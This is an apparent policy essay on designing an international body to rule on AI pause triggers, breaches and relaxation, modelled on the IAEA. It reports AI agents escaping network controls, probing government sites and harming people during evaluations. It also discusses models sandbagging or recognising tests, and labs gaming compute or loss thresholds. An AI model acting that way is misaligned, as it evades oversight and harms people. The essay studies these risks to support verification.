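# Who Should Judge When an AI Pause Is Triggered or Breached

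## What the body would decide, and who decides now

An AI pause is a temporary halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems. Frontier laboratories, the companies and state projects that build those systems, can pause alone, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did in 2026. Laboratories or governments could also agree to pause together if some danger sign appeared, but as of December 2026 no such agreement exists. If governments ever conclude one, somebody will have to decide whether the danger sign has appeared, whether everyone has really stopped, and when work may resume. An international body is one candidate, and the nearest models for it are the treaty bodies that deal with nuclear material, chemical weapons and epidemics.

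### Three rulings, four jobs

Such a body would make three kinds of ruling. A trigger ruling decides whether a pause trigger has occurred. A pause trigger is a condition, perhaps a test score or an accident, that the parties wrote down in advance and that obliges them to stop or slow specified work. A breach ruling decides whether a state or laboratory has broken the agreed limits. A relaxation ruling decides whether the conditions for loosening or lifting those limits are met.

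Rulings on triggers, breaches and relaxation call for different temperaments. A trigger ruling concerns the state of a technology and need not accuse anyone, but it may have to come within days. In a breach ruling, the body names a culprit, who will contest the ruling and may have hidden the evidence. A relaxation ruling requires something close to proof of a negative, that a danger has passed or that new safeguards hold, and the body must make it while idle computers are costing the parties a great deal of money.

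Each ruling also involves four jobs. Suppose one government suspects a foreign laboratory of training a model larger than the limits allow. Somebody has to collect evidence, such as electricity records and training logs. Experts then have to assess whether the records show a forbidden run. Somebody with authority has to make the finding, the official statement that a breach has occurred, and somebody has to order a response.

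| Ruling | Evidence to collect | Question to assess | Finding | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Test results, incident reports | Has the model or event reached the agreed danger level? | The trigger condition holds | The parties stop the specified work |
| Breach | Site visits, chip and power records, insiders' reports | Do the records fit what the party declared? | A named party broke the limits | Correction, a penalty, or release of the other parties from their own duties |
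| Relaxation | Safety tests, evidence of repairs | Do the safeguards now work? | The relaxation condition holds | The limits loosen, at once or in stages |

The same people can do all four jobs, but a group that both establishes the facts and chooses the response may let its reluctance to punish distort its account of what happened. Because the response is a choice with political and commercial consequences, anyone who fears it also has a motive to dispute the finding.

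A ruling is credible enough to sustain a pause if both the loser and the loser's rivals accept it. Suppose the body clears a laboratory in California of cheating and Beijing does not believe it. Chinese laboratories then have good reason to go back to work, and the pause collapses although nobody broke it. The pause also collapses if the body condemns the Californian laboratory, but Washington treats the finding as a Chinese manoeuvre and the laboratory carries on. Accuracy is not enough to prevent either outcome, because each side must also be able to see why the ruling is accurate. A government may still accept a ruling it thinks is mistaken, and comply with it, if it had a fair chance to answer the case and expects the same procedure to bind its rival next time.

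### How treaty bodies divide the work

Treaty bodies commonly divide these jobs among three organs. A conference of all member states usually meets once a year, passes the budget and chooses the members of a smaller governing council. The council meets more often and votes on cases that come up between conferences. A technical secretariat of permanent expert staff, led by a director-general, handles daily inspection and analysis. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, these organs are the Conference of the States Parties, the Executive Council and the Technical Secretariat. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a General Conference, a Board of Governors and a Secretariat, and the World Health Organization has a similar structure under other names.

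In the usual breach case, experts in the secretariat collect and assess the evidence, and the governments on the council decide whether to find a breach. The response may begin in the council, but both the chemical weapons body and the nuclear agency can refer a serious case to the United Nations Security Council, which neither controls. The process is weakest when the secretariat hands a damning report to the council, because the council's members are states and some are friendly with the accused.

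Part of this design fits AI awkwardly, because the members of treaty bodies are states, while companies do most of the work that a pause would stop. A company would have no seat, so its government would sign the treaty on its behalf, answer for its conduct and perhaps vote on its case.

### OpenAI as its own judge

For now there is no conference, council or secretariat, and the laboratory whose work is in question mostly does all four jobs itself. OpenAI's 2026 pauses are an example.

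Two events led to the pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, in an incident that became public in July. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this judgement came from internal evaluations. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the document in which OpenAI defines its own danger levels. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did have such capabilities and could, with the right tools and access, discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

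OpenAI explained the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It said it had decided to take the time its standards required, and it cited no rule that obliged it to stop.

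The end of the pause is harder to identify than the beginning. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, and it let these resume one by one as it judged each safe. By 18 August the two-week training pause had ended, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. So was the largest planned reinforcement learning run, for which OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended. The dates are also unclear, because OpenAI gave the length of the training pause but not its start date. Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), dates the company's first halt to July, which could mean the two-week pause or the earlier stop to tool-using runs. An outside judge would have needed a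 list of the suspended work, with a date for each item, before ruling on anything.

OpenAI's new internal procedure for alarms is a fairly well-built, small-scale trigger rule. When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Stopping a run whenever doubt remains is a demanding standard for an institution to set itself. But the people who apply it are all OpenAI employees, and some of them are on the research side, whose work would stop.

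Anthropic, a rival laboratory, reached the opposite conclusion about its own models in the same weeks. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since they were judging different models. But neither decision gave the other company, let alone a Chinese one, any reason to act.

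Both companies could also change the rules they were judging by. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February, Axios noted in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, during the Astra case, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both revisions may have good technical reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether a company moved a threshold because the science improved or because the threshold was about to restrict the company.

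*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a pilot exercise, run from 21 July to 11 August, in which one employee each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two could read internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. This was deep access by industry standards, but OpenAI staff escorted them throughout, and they had to work on OpenAI equipment that could not leave the premises, according to *外部评估人员发现OpenAI内部监控系统漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 relaying Reuters. The evaluators gave OpenAI their full 61-page report. OpenAI could delete sensitive passages from the public summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal what the deletions concerned. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards,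 but they had not verified the fixes.

Their brief was also narrow. Rein and Kaufman examined how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covered and whether an agent could disable it. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July and did not consider the changes OpenAI was then making to justify resuming work. Nobody had asked them to judge whether a pause was due, whether OpenAI was keeping to it, or whether it could end.

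### The September pause

The next halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to suspend all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted by IANS in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon places that decision within hours of another disclosure, on Friday 25 September, that OpenAI was reviewing several summer incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. So although most accounts date the pause from 20 September, it seems to have become general only some days later.

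OpenAI gave an unusually explicit reason for stopping. Its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network controls, which OpenAI publicly admitted. It said it would not resume until it had validated the repair and red-teamed the system, or deliberately attacked it to find further weaknesses. It also ruled out any further training of the model involved.

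The same company then decided that the condition held. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. On 28 September, three days before resuming, OpenAI had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it said laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documents could well serve as the evidence in a relaxation ruling, but someone with the power to refuse the relaxation would still have to review them.

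The METR and Redwood exercise had ended in August, so it provided no evidence about the September repair. The government agencies could examine their own websites. The Securities and Exchange Commission reported that no nonpublic information had been accessed, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any impact on its site or databases. But Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. Investigating such disputes is the job of a technical secretariat, and in September 2026 no one had that job.

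OpenAI appears to have judged itself in good faith. It stopped work at what it described as great cost, published facts that embarrassed it, and acted faster than any international council is likely to. A company knows its own systems best, and any future body would probably want laboratories to keep the power to stop a run immediately. But self-judgement fails to reassure competitors. When OpenAI announced that it was safe to resume, they had little to go on except its word, and a competitor that doubts that word has no reason to hold back.

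### The employees' letter, and whether a judge is premature

Many people inside the laboratories see the gap. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July by employees of the frontier companies, now has 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society may need the option to gain time, but that each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

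The letter's request is modest. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signatories do not call on anyone to pause now, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. The signatories also do not say who should decide when to pause. Later statements from the companies come closer to addressing this. OpenAI has promised to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats outside evaluators inside each laboratory as the key to verifying any commitment.

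Sceptics may object that choosing a judge is pointless because no pause will be agreed, and some evidence supports them. In the week of OpenAI's September halt, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, comments beneath it that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI's own halts are a partial exception, but they lasted only days or weeks.

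Negotiators have to settle who will judge before governments sign, because the choice of judge is one of the terms of the agreement. A government deciding whether to sign has to weigh the risk that the body will order its laboratories to stop on weak grounds and the risk that a rival will cheat and get away with it. Both risks depend on who collects the evidence and who votes on it. Until the draft settles those points, the government cannot tell what it is being offered, and a cautious one will refuse.

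This reply shows that an agreement is unlikely without a known judge, but not that a good judge would make one likely. Trump's stated worry was losing a lead. A body that could prove China had stopped too would partly address that worry, since the leader stays ahead if both sides keep to the pause. But it would give a president who thinks the dangers are overblown no reason to agree to a pause.

There is a case for doing the design work early even without a treaty. OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again, so the question of who may declare a pause over will come up again. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, says in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that laboratories should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

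## Writing a trigger that outsiders can rule on

A judge can only apply a trigger as written, so its wording decides much of the case in advance. If an agreement required laboratories to stop once AI became "dangerously capable", each government would interpret the phrase according to whether it wanted a pause. A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation, but the laboratory that would have to stop usually holds the data needed to check whether the threshold has been crossed.

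Drafters have four main kinds of trigger to choose from.

| Trigger | Measurement | Who holds the data | How a laboratory could stay just under the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | The laboratory and its data-centre operators; power companies hold traces | Train more efficiently, or shift work to stages the rule leaves out |
| Measured capability | Scores on agreed tests | The laboratory, unless outsiders run the tests | Submit a weaker version, or let the model underperform |
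| AI's share of AI research | Work done by AI, or the resulting gain in speed | The laboratory alone | Relabel the work, or keep a person nominally in charge |
| Incidents | Number and severity of harmful events | The laboratory, the victims and public agencies | Report late, grade events as minor, or look less hard |

### Training compute

Outsiders can check training compute more easily than the other three, because a large run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and enough electricity to show up in a power company's records. The laboratory also plans how much compute it will use before the run begins, so a judging body could rule in advance. The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, sets its limits in compute.

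Unfortunately, a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose the trigger is 10²⁶ operations and better methods cut that compute by a factor of three each year. Two years after signing, a training run just under the trigger would comply with the agreement but produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at signing.

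The factor of three is only an illustration, but the effect is large in practice. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see the company's figures. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. A treaty that set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in January would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

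In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on watching large computing clusters, since small unwatched ones may soon be enough to do dangerous work. A commenter pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. A compute threshold may therefore still catch the largest runs, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The parties could also lower the threshold as methods improve, but somebody would have to estimate how far methods had improved, largely from research that the laboratories keep secret.

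### Measured capability

A capability trigger targets the danger more directly, and AI companies' own safety frameworks already use the idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people who have basic training to build a biological weapon. An assessor can test for that capability by having novices work through a simulated version of the key steps, with and without the model, and comparing how often they succeed.

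The best-known measure of general ability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows by nearly 80% during a three-month procedure and tenfold between two annual conferences. The parties would have to set a trigger based on time horizon well below the level they fear, or the body would have to rule within days.

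The trend in AI time horizons is better established than their level, and a trigger depends on the level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time were systematically wrong. A measured horizon of 40 hours might then really be 17 or 92 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in March METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set the trigger at 24 hours, both sides of a dispute over whether it had been reached could have cited that measurement. METR has since added longer tasks.

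Negotiators should also avoid spacing thresholds by equal multiples. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Time horizons also work best as a measure where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could pass a threshold based on software tasks while remaining poor at choosing what to research, a skill that may matter more for the danger the parties have in mind.

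Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using a measurement from earlier in the process, pretraining loss. Often expressed as perplexity, it measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. He suggested in November that developers commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. In a post quoted at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he conceded that publishing OpenAI's own loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

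Loss does not measure anything a model gains from later reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions.

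A laboratory could also deliberately worsen its own score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text, its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would spot that at once. Subtler changes would be harder to judge, and some might be legitimate, since a company can have good reasons to change its training objective or the way it splits text into units. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They note that Pachocki's post does not name one.

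Even when outsiders run the tests, the model can affect the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the model hid anything, because it may not have acted on the thought. But an assessor who sees good behaviour in such a test can't be confident that the model would behave the same way if it believed nobody was testing it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that recognises tests and is capable of deception could appear benign and act differently after release, and argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to counter this.

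Evaluation awareness probably matters most for relaxation rulings, which depend on how a model behaves. For a trigger ruling, the worry is that a model performs below its ability, because its developer trained it to or because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

### AI's share of AI research

The employees' letter was chiefly about AI taking over AI research, so a trigger based on the share of that research done by AI would address its main concern. The trigger would first have to define how to measure that share. If AI wrote nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still chose every experiment, the share would be near 100% by lines of code but near zero by research decisions.

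METR has tried to measure speed instead. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but not necessarily all. If a treaty's trigger were "when AI doubles the pace of research", this evidence would not settle whether it had been met.

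METR also could not show the public why it reached its conclusions. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, a right Rein and Kaufman did not have in their OpenAI exercise. Even with that right, a judge in METR's position might be correct and still fail to persuade the Chinese government.

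Indirect evidence is a poor substitute for direct evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's staff survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring that requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

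One proxy is how a company allocates its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for a third-party auditor to check. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. The obvious way to cheat is to label capabilities work as safety research, and a company can drift into this without anyone intending to deceive. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not stop a determined cheat. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, but this estimate comes from analysis, not from a trial against a lab that was trying to cheat.

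Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, have a neater answer to the classification problem. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and outputs from the compute it counted as safety work, so it would gain little by hiding valuable capabilities research there. They also suggest letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. A judge can check a date far more easily than a share of compute, though the date could be disputed if a laboratory kept fine-tuning an old model.

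### Incidents

A trigger based on an incident requires no forecast, because the harm or near miss has already happened. Both of OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed incidents, as did a pause at AISI after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designed the tests. By 1 October it had made those changes and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI was still judging itself, but outsiders could compare what it had done with what it had promised.

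Simple incident counts are easy to distort in both directions. A laboratory that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one, so a trigger based on counts could penalise the more careful laboratory. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that someone who wants a pause could cause incidents deliberately. One public tracker counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors, so it would often be hard to say whether the model or its user was to blame. An incident trigger works better if it describes a type of event, such as an agent escaping its test environment, and sets a deadline for reporting it.

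Drafters can combine the four. Compute records, chip purchases and incidents are suited to opening a case because outsiders can see them, at least in part. Capability tests are better suited to deciding it. The text should then specify the test, the model version, the tools the model may use and who runs the test, since a laboratory could lower the score through its choice of any of these.

### How sure the body must be

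No test will give certainty, so the parties have to agree on a standard of proof. They can derive one from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the trigger condition really holds. If the body declares the trigger met and is wrong, the parties bear the cost of a false pause, C_false. If it declares nothing and the condition does hold, they bear the cost of a missed trigger, C_missed. The expected cost of declaring is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of staying silent is p × C_missed. Declaring is cheaper whenever

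p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a missed trigger is four times as bad as a false pause, the threshold probability is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. A country that leads in AI loses more from a false pause, so it will argue for a higher threshold. It is better to have that argument during the negotiations, before the evidence shows whose laboratory a low threshold would stop.

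Suppose that 5% of the models that come before the body are over the line, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are not, and the test raises 95 false alarms. If it also catches 90% of the dangerous models, it flags 45 of them, so 45 of the 140 positive results are correct. The probability after each result then depends on how many dangerous models the test catches:

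| Result | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | about 32% | about 21% |
| Negative | about 0.6% | about 2.8% |

With the better test, a positive result puts the risk well above the 20% threshold, and a negative one cuts it to about a ninth of what it was. With the weaker test, a positive result puts the risk just above the threshold, and a negative one cuts it by less than half.

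A laboratory that can lower its results can turn the better test into the weaker one without making it useless. Once the test catches fewer than 47.5% of dangerous models, even a positive result leaves the probability that the model is dangerous below 20%, so the body could not declare the trigger met whatever the score. Laboratories whose models are over the line have the most reason to lower their results, so a detection rate measured on cooperative laboratories will be too high. The body should instead measure the rate when someone is trying to defeat the test, for example by asking a team to hide a known capability and counting how often the evaluators find it.

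The first of two objections to the 20% standard is that somebody has to choose the starting figure of 5%. A government that starts at 2% would get only about 16% from a positive result on the better test, and would in good faith vote against a pause. The parties can avoid this by doing the arithmetic beforehand and writing the resulting score into the trigger. The judge then has to decide only whether the test was fair and what the score was.

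The other objection is that a body that pauses at a 32% probability of danger will be wrong about two times in three, and no institution survives that many false alarms for long. A short hold would help because it is less disruptive than a full pause, which justifies a lower threshold, and it leaves time for a second test. If that test is also positive and catches 90% of dangerous models, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 32% to about 81%. If it is negative, the probability falls back to 5%. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons, since a model that detects one may well detect the other.

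The formula gives a stricter standard for breach rulings because C_false is higher: a false accusation damages the accused and may release its rivals from the pause. If C_false equals the harm from a missed breach, the body should find a breach only when one is more likely than not.

### Conditions for lifting the limits

Finke examines how an agreement to limit training compute should end, assuming that NATO's members and China have signed it. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none of them defines what success would end it. Their terms for ending mostly cover states that want to leave early.

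Finke proposes four desiderata for a relaxation condition. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies are working to satisfy it on paper. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when it holds. Preservation of sovereignty means that a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks them in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability, precedent, and rates seven options:

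| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
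| Leaving the condition to be specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. It is the only option that Finke rates high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to specify it. One candidate criterion is that a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated all ten within five days, so a body that had lifted a pause after the private trial would have been proved wrong.

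This is why the recommendation is to postpone the question. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing its restrictions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, and they would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

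This makes sense for drafting, because conditions written in 2026 would concern models nobody has seen. But I would give verifiability more weight than Finke does, at least where the parties distrust each other. An accurate condition is of little use if Washington and Beijing can each honestly report a different answer. The limits should also be lifted in steps, as Finke envisages. Laboratories will keep finding better methods during a pause, and Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress would allow very fast catch-up growth once the limits ended.

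### Who has to prove what

The standard of proof sets how much evidence is enough, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing, as it often will be in AI.

A workable rule would divide the burden of proof between the body and the laboratory. If the body had to prove that a trigger had occurred, a laboratory could avoid a finding by withholding its records, while requiring the laboratory to prove that it had not would let a rival halt its work with an unsupported accusation. The body would first have to point to something concrete, such as an incident or an unexplained cluster of chips. The laboratory would then have a few days to produce the data listed in the treaty, and if it refused, the body could treat the trigger as met. OpenAI's 30-minute alarm rule already works roughly like this inside the company, and the nuclear agency's board can act when inspectors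 are unable to verify that no material has been diverted. Because companies have legitimate secrets, the penalty for refusal should apply only to the listed data, and only if the body has offered to inspect it in confidence.

Whoever wants to lift a pause should bear the burden of proof, because they hold the evidence and gain from a favourable ruling. The earlier arithmetic also supports this. Suppose the body paused work when the probability was 32%. If the model now passes the better test, the probability falls to 5% and work can resume. If it passes only the weaker test, the probability is still about 21%, which is above the threshold. The pause should therefore stay in place if a laboratory that failed a good test has since passed only a weaker one.

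A pause could last indefinitely, because a council member whose own laboratories are behind can always ask for one more test. The treaty should therefore list the tests that are enough to end the pause and give the body a deadline for ruling on the results.

Finke's five-year term instead puts the burden of persuasion on those who want to keep the limits, because the limits lapse if the parties reach no agreement. That makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also lets a government eager to race end the limits by refusing every proposal until the term runs out. If the limits stayed in place until everyone agreed otherwise, the most cautious government would have the same veto, and few governments would sign. A one-time automatic extension of two years would at least keep the limits from lapsing when a government stalls in the fifth year.

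## How the nuclear agency separates the inspectors' report from the vote

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of practice judging governments suspected of cheating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections to check that none of their nuclear material goes into bombs. Inspectors establish the facts, and a board of governments votes on whether those facts amount to a breach.

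### From a declaration to the Security Council

The process starts with a declaration by the state. The terms come from a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors test the accounts with their own measurements. For each part of a plant, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

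Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should hold 550 kg. If inspectors measure 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, but the gap may be measurement error if the measurements could be off by 4 kg. The agency therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the result. Between visits it relies on cameras and seals. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained almost 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

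The state keeps some control over the inspection. It can object to an inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else, although repeated refusals go to the Board of Governors. The state can also keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there, much as OpenAI did with the evaluators from METR and Redwood.

Agency staff sort out most problems themselves. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) distinguishes discrepancies, which staff and the state can readily resolve, from anomalies, which might be signs that the state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. An unresolved anomaly may go to the Board.

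Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the 35-member Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and must report the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for supplied materials back, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions.

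The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this sequence as automatic in theory. In practice, the Board has wide discretion because "non-compliance" has no agreed definition. Carlson interprets the term as a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the agreement, and recommends that the agency and its members work out a common definition.

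### Seats, staff and money

The outgoing Board designates 13 of the next Board's 35 members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region. An AI body that copied this rule would in effect reserve seats for the United States and China. The Statute has no rule that stops a member from voting on its own case, so an AI treaty would need to add one.

A finding needs a simple majority of the members voting, while the budget needs two-thirds. If all 35 members vote, 12 governments can block the agency's budget but not a finding. Members pay according to a scale modelled on the UN's, and a member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote.

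The Board appoints the Director General, who oversees the inspectors, for four years with the General Conference's approval. Staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and governments promise not to influence them. But the Board is part of the agency, and the Statute puts the Director General under its control. A government can therefore still try to assemble a Board majority to direct the Director General.

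The agency employs roughly 2,500 people, and its regular budget for safeguards was around €150 million a year in the early 2020s. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, at more than 1,300 sites. That is an average of about 11 days per site. A pause on frontier AI would cover far fewer companies and sites, so a much smaller inspectorate could keep people at each of them all year.

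### How much material, and how fast

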